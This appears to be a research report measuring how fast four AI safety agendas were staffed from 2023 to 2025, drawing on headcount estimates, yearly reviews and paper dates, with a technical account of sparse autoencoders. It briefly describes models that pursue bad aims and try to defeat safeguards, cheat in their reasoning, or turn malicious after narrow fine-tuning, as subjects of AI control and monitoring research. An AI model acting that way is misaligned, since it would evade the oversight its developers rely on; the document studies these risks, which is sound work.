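# How fast the AI safety field staffed new research agendas, 2023–2025

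## The four research agendas and the field that took them up

AI safety researchers look for ways to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether because a system pursues aims its makers did not intend or because people misuse it. Much of the technical work belongs to a research agenda, which is a line of work with a shared question and method that several people or groups pursue across many papers. An agenda usually begins with a single paper, or two published close together. Some agendas then attract dozens of researchers, while others never grow beyond the few people who proposed them.

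Between 2023 and 2025 four agendas grew quickly: sparse autoencoders, AI control, emergent misalignment and chain-of-thought monitorability. All four concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train these models first to predict text, then to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

### What each agenda asks

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for reading what happens inside a language model. Each piece of text produces a pattern of numbers, called activations, across thousands of simple units called neurons. The pattern is hard to interpret one neuron at a time because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition,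 in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these concepts. It turns the activations x into a longer list of numbers c, most of them zero, and rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the activations from that list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises large or numerous entries in c, and α sets the balance between them. Each entry corresponds to a "feature", which ideally stands for one thing a person can recognise.

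Cunningham and colleagues published in September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic followed on 4 October with *Towards Monosemanticity*. The Anthropic team split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including, according to Anthropic's summary of the paper, separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The safety motive is that a developer who can read a model's internals might catch it deceiving people, or might watch for a worrying feature and turn it down to change the model's behaviour. The agenda was also partly a follow-up to earlier work. Anthropic researchers had named this general approach in a 2022 paper as one of three ways to deal with superposition, and Bricken and colleagues credit outside researchers who took it up independently and published interim reports, then the Cunningham paper.

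AI control is the study of which safeguards would still prevent serious harm if a capable model had bad aims and were trying to defeat those safeguards. By contrast, most alignment research tries to give models the right aims, or to find out what aims they have. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, set out the approach in *AI Control* in December 2023. The argument for this work is that companies deploy models even though nobody can reliably test whether a model deserves trust. Its proponents have in mind models of roughly human ability, and they do not expect it to contain a model far more capable than the people and systems monitoring it.

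Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears in a model after fine-tuning on one narrow bad task. Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also gave malicious answers on subjects unrelated to code. The agenda asks why and when this happens, and how a developer could notice or reverse it. Developers fine-tune models constantly and cannot inspect every example. If a small amount of bad data can change a model's behaviour in general, tests limited to the fine-tuning task will miss the change.

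Some AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. A person or a second AI system can read that text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. CoT monitorability is how well such a reader can predict or detect what the model is doing. It may be poor, because the written reasoning need not match the computation that produces the answer, and some ways of training a model could make it worse by making the text less informative. In July 2025, the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argued for studying and preserving monitorability. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and their co-authors came from several competing AI companies, as well as from nonprofits and government. Other researchers had already worked on the question, so July 2025 marks the public call for this research rather than its beginning.

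### Who could respond

An outsider with a new idea in AI safety can try to interest roughly six kinds of institution. The staff figures below come from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) and are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one.

- Company safety teams work inside the firms that build the leading models and can experiment on systems that outsiders never see; McAleese gives Anthropic 40 technical FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15.
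- Government institutes study and test models on behalf of the state, and the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50, is the largest entry on his technical list.
- Nonprofits such as Redwood Research (10) and METR (31), which measures what AI systems can do unaided, live largely on donations and choose their own questions.
- University groups, such as David Bau's interpretability group (12), consist mostly of a professor and doctoral students, who can take up a new topic without anyone founding or reorganising anything.
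- Fellowship programmes such as MATS place newer researchers with an experienced mentor for a few months, and since such programmes run once or twice a year with short application windows, as cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) notes, a new idea may have to wait for the next intake.
- Funders, above all the philanthropic foundation Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), pay for much of the work outside the companies.

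Different kinds of organisation also work together. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues lists EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, alongside MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research, a young organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour. Some organisations fit none of the six kinds, such as Goodfire, an interpretability startup founded in 2024 that already had 29 FTEs on McAleese's list a year later.

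### How many people that was

McAleese estimates that about 400 FTEs worked on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. He divides them into technical and non-technical work (policy, governance and advocacy). The fourth column below is calculated from his 2022 and 2025 estimates, and the fifth is the growth rate he reports from fitting a curve to his 2025 data.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Yearly growth between the two estimates | Yearly growth from the fitted curve |
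|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | 21% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% | about 30% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | not given |

The two growth columns should agree, but for non-technical work they differ widely. Projecting back from 500 people at 30% growth a year gives around 230 in 2022, more than twice the number McAleese reported at the time. The most likely explanation is that his later list is more complete, so some of the apparent growth is people who were already in the field but hadn't been counted. The 30% can only be an average, because he fits the non-technical data with a straight line, which has no constant percentage growth. The technical figures are more consistent, and 21 to 26% a year is a reasonable working range for them. These are the figures that matter here, since all four agendas are technical.

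He used Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool from Google, to find organisations, then visited their websites himself to estimate their staff. Where only part of an organisation worked on AI safety, he guessed the share. The technical list came to 70 organisations, 67 of them still active, with 604 active FTEs. His 2022 model had predicted 484 for 2025. He compiled the new list in September 2025, so it misses organisations founded in the last months of that year. He gave the same explanation to a reader who thought the curve was starting to flatten.

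The historical curve is weak because the table gives only one headcount per organisation, alongside its founding year. For example, it lists Google DeepMind with 30 safety FTEs and a founding year of 2010, when it certainly did not have that many. The 2025 figure deserves more weight than those for earlier years.

Readers also objected to the level of McAleese's estimates. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research centre, argued that McAleese had counted people who work at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. This left out full-time AI safety academics outside those organisations and many Chinese groups, including some that explicitly call their work AI safety. The list gave the commenter's own centre 10 FTEs, and he put the true figure at about 18. Other entries were too high. The non-technical list credits the Leverhulme Centre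 for the Future of Intelligence with 25 FTEs, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work bore on the most advanced AI. The first commenter expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting, and McAleese accepted his main point.

That objection matters when measuring how fast an agenda gains researchers. A doctoral student might read the emergent misalignment paper, spend five months on a follow-up and then return to a thesis on something else. That student has contributed to the agenda but doesn't appear in a list of organisations. Such people can respond to a new idea sooner than anyone who must first hire a team, so a count by organisation is likely to miss some of the earliest contributors.

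Other estimates are mostly higher. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, estimated that around 400 people were working directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe in January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* adds that about three quarters of them did technical research. That matches McAleese's 2022 figures almost exactly, but the interval is so wide that the match is weak evidence. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, which has a forum copy dated May 2026, called the figure of 1,100 a possible undercount and suggested "a few thousand" instead. The gap may be partly due to scope, since 80,000 Hours counts work on the most important risks from AI in general, including loss of control, the concentration of power and the welfare of AI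 systems. It also publishes no list of organisations behind its number, so nobody can check it entry by entry. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told a reader of his newsletter in an undated reply that the people working on misalignment alone number "thousands rather than tens of thousands". He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates, which were still unpublished when he wrote.

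McAleese's 600 technical FTEs therefore look more like a lower bound than a central estimate for 2025, and the true figure could plausibly be twice as high. Even then, the field would be small enough that the people working on a single popular idea would be a noticeable share of the total. Thirty people on a new agenda would be 5% of the technical researchers he counted.

Much of the capacity was also new. Thirty of the technical organisations in McAleese's table were founded in 2023 or later, and they account for about 240 of the 600 FTEs. A team formed in 2024 could start on an idea from the previous winter without dropping an older project, which may partly explain how the agendas of these years were staffed.

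The table does not show how many people worked on each agenda, because its categories don't match the agendas and McAleese assigns each organisation to only one category. It lists ten organisations and 122 FTEs under interpretability, which covers more than sparse autoencoders. AI control has 11 FTEs, ten at Redwood Research and one at a smaller group called Luthien, and CoT monitoring has four, all at a group called Geodesic. Emergent misalignment has no category, and Truthful AI, the group behind its founding paper, appears with three FTEs under "LLM safety". All 40 of Anthropic's people count as interpretability researchers, whatever they do, and the AI Security Institute's 50 all count under evaluations. The control total therefore leaves out anyone at either place who worked on control.

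Once an idea in AI safety is public, how many months pass before other people work on it, and through which channels do they come? The answer matters to anyone deciding whether to start on an idea early, because early work is worth less if others would have done it a few months later anyway. Answering this for each agenda requires dated evidence: papers, announcements of new teams, fellowship places, grants and the yearly public lists of agendas known as the shallow reviews.

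## Measuring the time from a proposal to a staffed agenda

The lag of a step is the number of months from the agenda's start date to that step. If a founding paper appears on 1 March and an outside group publishes experiments on the same question on 1 July, the lag to the first outside follow-up is four months.

A single lag is weak evidence of how quickly an agenda was staffed. A keen student can write a follow-up within weeks, and the agenda may still never get a second researcher. Seven steps measured together give better evidence.

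| Step | What counts |
|---|---|
| First outside follow-up | A follow-up paper or substantial post by people who neither wrote the founding work nor belong to the group behind it |
| First paper from a large company | Staff of a company that trains leading models publish on the agenda; if such a company wrote founding work, a second company has to publish |
| Tenth follow-up | The tenth paper or post whose main question comes from the founding work, whoever wrote it |
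| First fellowship stream | Fellows start work under a mentor whose stated topic is the agenda |
| First dedicated team | An organisation other than the founders' own announces a team whose main job is the agenda |
| First grant call | A funder publishes a call that names the agenda among the topics it will pay for |
| First conference | A conference or workshop devoted to the agenda opens |

The steps may happen in a different order, and some need far more resources than others. A follow-up may take one person a few months, while a team needs salaries, a manager and usually somebody's approval. It is reasonable to call an agenda staffed once people outside the founding group have paid time set aside for it, which in practice means a fellowship stream or a dedicated team.

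The lag between a founding paper and a follow-up paper overstates how long researchers took to respond, because it includes the time they spent on the project. If a project takes five months and its paper comes out seven months after the founding paper, the researchers started after about two months, which is the better measure of how fast the field reacts. But authors rarely record when they began. The dates of team announcements can also mislead, since a team may announce itself long after its members started, or before it has hired any.

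### When the clock starts

The default start date is the date of the first public paper that states the agenda. This works well for emergent misalignment, where one paper in February 2025 reported a surprising result and follow-up papers studied the question it raised. For the other three agendas, the start date is open to dispute.

Anthropic published its founding paper on sparse autoencoders about a month or less after Cunningham and colleagues published theirs. A large interpretability project takes longer than that, so the two groups were clearly working in parallel. In general, a lag of only a few weeks is better evidence of work already under way than of a fast response. The lag could also reasonably be measured from an earlier date, that of the interim reports that preceded both papers.

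AI control has the same problem. Redwood Research published *AI Control* in December 2023, but shortly before that, the first yearly shallow review had already counted roughly ten people working on Redwood's "control evaluations". Its author, who signs only as Gavin, listed one big post on the work as published and another as in progress. For CoT monitorability, the gap is longer. Gavin's review also lists "externalised reasoning oversight" at Anthropic, which means having a model reason in readable English and using that text to supervise it. The position paper calling for research on CoT monitorability came more than a year and a half later.

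The lag also depends on which version of a proposal it is measured from. Researchers in this field usually post a preprint first, and a journal version can take a year or more, so many follow-ups would have a negative lag if measured from the journal version. Measuring from the first blog post could make the lag too long, because a post may suggest an idea without enough detail for anyone to build on.

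Some of this uncertainty cancels out. Moving an agenda's start date back by three months adds three months to every lag measured from that date, but it doesn't change the time between later steps, such as the first outside paper and the first dedicated team. The start date still affects comparisons between agendas: if one seems to have been staffed three months faster than another, choosing a different founding document could erase the difference.

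### Follow-ups and citations

Citation counts overstate uptake, though they are easy to get from databases. A paper can cite the founding work as background, as one example among many, or as a reason to worry about something else, and none of these citations means that another researcher has started working on the agenda.

Even lists that people have sorted by topic include too much. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 17 outputs under emergent misalignment. One is the founding paper, and two are posts, *The Rise of Parasitic AI* and *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, whose subjects seem to have little to do with fine-tuning on a narrow task. That leaves 14 plausible follow-ups. At least one of those is a judgement call, *Subliminal Learning*, a paper on how models pass on behavioural traits through hidden signals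 in data.

The control list is even looser. Seven of its titles concern safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, and only two of the seven mention control. Another title, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, appears to use "control" in a different sense, taken from research on what agents have incentives to influence. Since even a list sorted by subject includes papers this loosely related, an unsorted citation count will include many more.

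The narrower class of follow-up papers is therefore the better source for dating steps, though the longer lists of outputs still give a rough idea of an agenda's size.

### The three shallow reviews

Arb Research, a small research group, has produced a shallow review every year since 2023. Each review lists many research agendas in technical AI safety, most with a one-sentence description, names of researchers, recent outputs, critics, funders and a guess at the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). The group itself calls the reviews shallow. Its members aren't experts in most of the agendas and spend little time on each.

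In 2023 Gavin included an agenda if he had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. He expected the post to contain more than ten inaccurate claims and invited readers to complain. For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the group spent about an hour on each entry. The group collected every post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, reviewed the top 100, and also searched conferences and preprints. Gavin wrote the first review without funding, and Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* records a $5,000 grant for an update.

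The 2025 edition was a larger effort. It covered 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, and the group spent about two hours on each entry. According to the *Methodology* page on its website, the group gathered more than 3,000 links and used a language model to filter and sort them. The group then went through the results by hand because the automated pass had systematically missed things. Ten friends read the draft, and the group asked 50 researchers to quickly check the parts they knew.

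The next table lists the entries that best match the four agendas. The output counts for 2023 and 2024 are the number of items on each list. Any question marks are Gavin's.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | no separate entry | 17 outputs, 10–50 FTEs | 44 outputs, 50–100 FTEs |
| AI control | 5 outputs in two entries, "10?" FTEs in one of them | 5 outputs, 9 FTEs | 22 outputs, 5–50 FTEs |
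| CoT monitorability | 2 outputs, FTEs unknown | 1 output, 1 FTE | 17 outputs, 10–100 FTEs |
| Emergent misalignment | not yet proposed | not yet proposed | 17 outputs, 10–50 FTEs |

The matches are rough because the group redraws its categories each year. In 2023 it put Anthropic's sparse autoencoder paper under "ambitious mech interp", meaning the attempt to reverse-engineer everything a model computes, and listed "80?" FTEs for that category. The 2024 entry for sparse autoencoders is narrower, so its lower figure of 10–50 FTEs is not evidence that people left.

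The list had no entry named "control" in 2023. Gavin first listed control evaluations, which test safeguards by secretly swapping in a model that is trying to defeat them. One reader pointed out that the list was missing the safeguards themselves, which were a separate line of work. Another suggested that the whole area deserved its own category under its best-known name, "AI Control". Gavin then added an entry called "Safety scaffolds", thanked Zach Stein-Perlman for resolving the matter, and noted that Redwood conceived of the two entries as one initiative. The record of control in its first months therefore depends partly on who happened to read the post and comment.

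The entries for CoT monitorability are the loosest match. The 2023 figure refers to externalised reasoning oversight at Anthropic. In 2024 the group moved that entry to a list of agendas without public outputs. The closest active agenda that year was a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project to keep a model's reasoning informative by paraphrasing the reasoning and separating it from the polished answer. The 2025 entry is much broader. Its window also opened more than seven months before the July position paper, so the 17 outputs can't all be responses to that paper.

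The reviews cannot date any of the seven steps, because a yearly list shows only that something happened within about twelve months. The lags have to be calculated from the papers and announcements. The reviews add a rough measure of size, which the same group made in broadly the same way three years in a row.

### Correcting for a longer list

Arb Research reports that its reviews included about 200 links in 2023, about 300 in 2024 and about 800 in 2025. It explains the increase by saying, "We looked harder and the field has grown." Raw output counts therefore combine the effects of a more thorough search and growth in the field.

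The field's growth can explain only a small part of the last jump. Arb Research estimates that the field grew around 20% a year, close to the 21% that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives for technical researchers. Growth at that rate would have increased the list from 300 links to 360. The actual list was 2.2 times longer than that, so most of the increase must come from the wider search or from each researcher publishing more.

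A simple correction is to divide each agenda's outputs by the year's total. In 2025, sparse autoencoders had 44 of about 800 links (5.5%), and emergent misalignment had 17 (2.1%). But the *Methodology* page also gives the number of links included in the review as about 700, and the last column of the table uses that total instead.

| Share of the year's links | 2023 (of 200) | 2024 (of 300) | 2025 (of 800) | 2025 (of 700) |
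|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | no entry | 5.7% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| AI control | 2.5% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| CoT monitorability | 1.0% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Emergent misalignment | not yet proposed | not yet proposed | 2.1% | 2.4% |

Using 700 instead of 800 raises every 2025 share by a seventh and leaves the order of the agendas unchanged. The 800 figure is better for comparisons across years because Arb Research gives it in the same sentence as the 200 and 300 figures and presumably counted all three the same way.

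The correction matters most for sparse autoencoders, whose outputs rose from 17 to 44 while their share of Arb Research's list hardly changed. Control outputs rose more than fourfold, and their share rose by about two thirds. CoT monitorability rose from one output to 17, and from 0.3% to 2.1% of the list. Any reasonable correction would still show a rise, although part of it reflects the broader entry.

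Dividing by the total assumes that the more thorough search in 2025 found extra papers on every agenda at the same rate, and it probably didn't. Much of the new effort went into academic preprints. The group searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "AI safety" and collected all papers by about 120 researchers. Such a search adds more papers to an agenda with many university authors than to one whose researchers mostly post on forums that the 2024 review had already covered. Work on control appeared more on the forums in 2024, so it probably grew faster than its share suggests. Work on sparse autoencoders, a popular subject in universities, may have declined somewhat.

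Shares can also mislead because they always add up to 100%. If one topic suddenly produces a hundred papers, every other agenda's share falls even if nobody has left it.

### What practitioners said in mid-2024

*How the AI safety technical landscape has changed in the last year* (tlevin, 2024) provides a partial, independent view of the same period. The post, published on 26 July 2024, contains answers from five people, three of them anonymous, to the question of how technical AI safety had changed since September 2023. The question was asked in the Slack channel of Constellation, a workspace for AI safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area.

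Zach Stein-Perlman answered that control was "on the rise". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said sparse autoencoders were a really big deal in his subfield and the focus of many of its top teams, but had yet to beat simpler methods in a fair comparison on a real task. He also named tests for dangerous capabilities as a new focus of companies and governments. The anonymous respondents mentioned better demonstrations of misaligned models, resistance to jailbreaks, safety cases and information security. Nobody mentioned monitoring a model's chain of thought.

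This fits the counts well for two of the agendas. Sparse autoencoders were by far the largest of the four in the 2024 review, and CoT monitorability had one output and one FTE. The sources disagree on control. According to the lists, control did not grow between 2023 and 2024. It had five outputs each year, about ten FTEs in 2023 and nine in 2024, and a smaller share of the links in 2024.

The practitioners were probably right about control. Five items are too few to show a trend, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists them under the heading "Some outputs", so the list is incomplete. One of the five is a whole sequence of posts, which counts as one output here. The review's introduction also says that a turn towards control seemed to have continued that year. People in the field have conversations, see job moves and read drafts, so they can notice an agenda growing before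 it produces many papers.

The survey is still a weak check. It covered only five people from one workspace, and Redwood is also in the Bay Area, so the respondents were well placed to hear about control early. The two sources are not fully independent either. Stein-Perlman is the reader whom Gavin thanks in the 2023 review's entry on safety scaffolds, and Nanda is among the people thanked for help with that review. Nanda also works on sparse autoencoders.

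### Errors that remain

The FTE ranges are too wide to show growth in most cases. The estimate for control went from 9 FTEs in 2024 to 5–50 in 2025, so the agenda could have lost nearly half its staff or grown more than fivefold. The estimate for CoT monitorability is 10–100 FTEs. Sparse autoencoders went from 10–50 FTEs to 50–100, so some growth is likely, but the ranges allow anything from no change to a tenfold increase.

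Part of the difficulty is deciding who counts. A researcher on the causal foundations of agency wrote in to correct the 2023 review and put the number at 4 to 8 full-time staff, depending on how one counts doctoral students' part-time work. Gavin's entry now uses that range. Even the group itself could only narrow the figure to within a factor of two, and an outsider with an hour or two per entry can't do much better.

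Some people also appear under more than one agenda. The 2025 review lists James Chua and Owain Evans under both emergent misalignment and CoT monitoring, and Leo Gao under both CoT monitoring and sparse autoencoders. The four ranges add up to 75 to 300 FTEs, or between an eighth and a half of the 600 technical FTEs in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The true total could fall outside that range, because nobody knows how much of it is double counting.

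Some papers are also listed more than once. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, from OpenAI, appears in four places in the 2025 review, including OpenAI's entry. One paper that stress-tests CoT monitorability is on both the control and CoT lists. *Subversion Strategy Eval* is listed as a control output in both 2024 and 2025. The CoT list includes both an OpenAI paper and the company's blog post about the same work. A single repeat has little effect, but two or three on a list of 17 or 22 change the result by more than a tenth.

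The machine sorting also introduced some errors. A commenter from AE Studio, a consultancy with an alignment team, reported that three titles in its 2025 entry did not exist, although the links led to real work under other names. A critique in the same entry had a made-up title and a placeholder instead of an address. Arb Research has since corrected the titles. Because the links were right, the number of outputs was also right, but the commenter could not tell how many other entries had the same fault.

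The reviews use public information, so they miss private work altogether, and some of the largest safety teams are in companies that publish only part of what they do. Anthropic's externalised reasoning oversight, for example, had two papers on the 2023 list and no public output in 2024. The team may have stopped or may have kept working without publishing, and the list of papers doesn't show which. For an agenda that companies pursue in private, the public record will give a start date that is too late and a headcount that is too low.

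None of this addresses the most serious bias, which is in the choice of agendas. This section covers sparse autoencoders, control, emergent misalignment and CoT monitorability because they grew, but the 2025 review alone lists about 70 agendas. The lags for these four show how long staffing took where it happened, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a new proposal is to attract anyone. For that, data on the agendas that stayed small is just as important. Many agendas don't last. In 2023, Gavin wrote that the live agendas had "changed completely" in his five years in the field.

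## Sparse autoencoders: fast entry in 2024 and a partial retreat in 2025

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a long enough public record to show researchers leaving the area as well as entering it. Between October 2023 and June 2024, teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all published on the method. In March 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it was putting less effort into SAEs, partly because a much simpler tool had outperformed them on a task the team cared about. Papers on SAEs continued to appear after the announcement.

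### How a sparse autoencoder works

The language model itself stays fixed throughout. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, the work goes like this:

1. The researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record its activations at one point in the network. Each token (a word or part of a word) gives one list of numbers, x. In the smaller of their two main models, x has 512 entries.
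2. An encoder turns x into a longer list, c = ReLU(Mx + b). M is a matrix with one row per feature, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero.
3. A decoder rebuilds the activations as x̂ = Mᵀc. In other words, it adds up the features' directions, each weighted by its entry in c.
4. Training adjusts M and b to reduce the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁, over millions of recorded activations.
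5. A language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a short description of it. It then uses that description to predict the feature's activity on other passages, and the feature's interpretability score is the correlation between prediction and reality.

The loss needs both terms. With only the first, an SAE could rebuild x almost perfectly but use too many nonzero entries in c for anyone to interpret. Switching every feature off would minimize the second term on its own. Even with both terms, an SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making the rows of M longer and the entries in c smaller. Cunningham and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each row.

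The penalty also makes the SAE record features as weaker than they are, which researchers call shrinkage. Suppose a feature should have a strength of 5 and α is 2. If nothing else is active, the loss is (5 − c)² + 2c, which is lowest at c = 4, so the SAE records a strength of 4 instead of 5. Much of the technical work of 2024 went into avoiding shrinkage.

### From toy data to GPT-4

The modern line of work starts with Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, from December 2022. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety startup Conjecture, made artificial activations by mixing known features and tested whether an SAE could recover them. To their slight surprise, it recovered nearly all of them. Their results on a small language model were incomplete and looked different from the toy results, but they published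 anyway so that others could build on the idea.

At first, only a few other researchers took up the work. *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* says the original team had found little time for the project since that report. The team's code was proprietary, so outside researchers rebuilt the toy experiment and shared their own version in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. They also mention replications by Adam Shai and by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. Bricken had commented on the interim report before it came out, and he became the first author of Anthropic's October 2023 paper.

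In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues moved from toy data to two small open language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Their main comparison used an SAE with twice as many features as x has entries. On average, the features scored higher for interpretability than single neurons or the directions found by standard statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last one. Scores also varied between individual features, and the first five in one layer ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

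A second experiment tested whether the features affected the model's output. The model had to complete sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the answer depends on who else is in the story. The researchers replaced some feature values with those from the same sentence with a different name. They had to change fewer SAE features than statistical components to shift the model's answer by the same amount.

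Bricken and colleagues used a model with only one layer but far more training data, 8 billion recorded activations. Their SAEs ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. They also reported that they could not find a satisfactory score for whether an SAE was working, although researchers in most of machine learning have a simple score for checking progress. This problem would matter later.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 21 May 2024) showed that SAEs could work on a model people actually used, Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. The researchers trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Others responded to deception, flattery and security holes in code. The researchers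 warned against reading much into these, since a model can represent lying without lying itself. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so most of its capacity was wasted.

OpenAI followed in June with *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 and reduced the share of dead features to 7%. They replaced the size penalty with "TopK", which keeps the k largest entries in c and sets the rest to zero. This avoids shrinkage and lets the researcher choose exactly how many features are active.

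In the same paper, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The SAE scored 98.2% on the measure used in earlier papers, but that measure compares the reconstruction with deleting the activations entirely, and they pointed out that even a very poor SAE can score well on it.

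Google DeepMind's team published two methods for reducing shrinkage within four months. In April, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) split the encoder into two parts, one that determines which features are active and one that estimates how strongly. In July, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature, leaves values above it unchanged and sets values below it to zero. On Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, JumpReLU gave a better reconstruction than either the gated design or TopK for the same number of active features. The team then used JumpReLU for *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public release of SAEs in August.

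Several researchers were by then working on this part of the agenda. DeepMind reported a better method about a month after OpenAI published TopK. Glen Taggart had found in parallel that a method similar to the one in the April paper improved SAE training, according to that paper's acknowledgements. Six months after Anthropic's first paper, at least two researchers had independently found much the same fix for the same fault.

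### How the lag depends on the start date

| Step | Date | Months from the interim report (December 2022) | Months from Cunningham and colleagues (September 2023) | Months from Bricken and colleagues (October 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first SAE paper | October 2023 | 10 | 1 or less | 0 |
| Google DeepMind's gated SAE paper | April 2024 | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| OpenAI's scaling paper | June 2024 | 18 | 9 | 8 |

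The choice of start date affects both the measured time to the first paper from a large company and which paper counts as the first. Anthropic's paper came ten months after the interim report and less than one month after Cunningham and colleagues' paper. If the count starts with Anthropic's paper, the first from another large company is DeepMind's, six months later.

The figure of less than one month reflects parallel work, and Bricken had been involved since before the interim report came out. It took ten months for a promising result on artificial data to become a serious project at a well-funded company, whose staff knew about the result from the beginning. DeepMind's six months are the best available estimate of how quickly a second company could respond to a demonstration on a real language model, but they include the time needed to do the research. If the DeepMind researchers were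 already working on SAEs before October 2023, the six months are not a response time.

The September 2023 paper isn't an outside follow-up to the interim report either. Sharkey is one of its authors, by then at Apollo Research.

### People and companies

Author lists give a rough idea of how Anthropic staffed the work. Its October 2023 paper has 24 authors and its May 2024 paper has 26. Only 12 names are on both, so 14 people joined the author list in under eight months. Templeton and colleagues describe scaling SAEs as a major priority for the interpretability team then. Some of the 14 probably moved over from other projects at Anthropic or helped briefly. At least one, Hoagy Cunningham, came from outside. Cunningham was first author of the September 2023 paper and had earlier been affiliated with EleutherAI and the MATS fellowship. Hiring the author of a rival paper lets a company staff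 a new agenda quickly, but it doesn't increase the total number of people working on that agenda.

OpenAI's paper came from the interpretability group within Superalignment, the company's team for controlling systems much smarter than people. Arb Research noted in its 2025 review that Superalignment had no named successor. OpenAI therefore risked losing some of its capacity for this work for reasons unrelated to whether SAEs worked.

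The startup Goodfire is the clearest example of a company that grew around SAEs. Its 29 full-time equivalents made up nearly a quarter of those McAleese listed under interpretability in 2025. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes SAEs as the most successful kind of "interpreter model" so far, and the first work it cites is the interim report. Not all 29 people worked on SAEs, but a company that wants to sell interpretability has a strong reason to keep funding the method while it looks like the best one available.

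### DeepMind's test and its result

By early 2025 SAEs had improved on every internal measure, but researchers still didn't know whether SAEs were useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if the method would one day help with ambitious tasks, it should already make something new possible. They described their test of this in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, published in March 2025.

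The task was to use the internal activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful. The simple tool was a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights learned from labelled examples, and turns it into a yes or no. The competing SAE probes did the same using only a few SAE features.

The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and kept 1,014 similar ones for validation. Another 3,850 came from different datasets and used jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. Some prompts only looked harmful, for example because they asked the model to put a nasty request into capital letters. The researchers expected the linear probe to do better on familiar prompts and the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar ones. They thought an SAE probe would be less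 likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data because it has only a few meaningful concepts to work with.

They got the opposite result. The score was AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe with a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training prompts. SAE probes with about 20 features did well on the training and validation prompts but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

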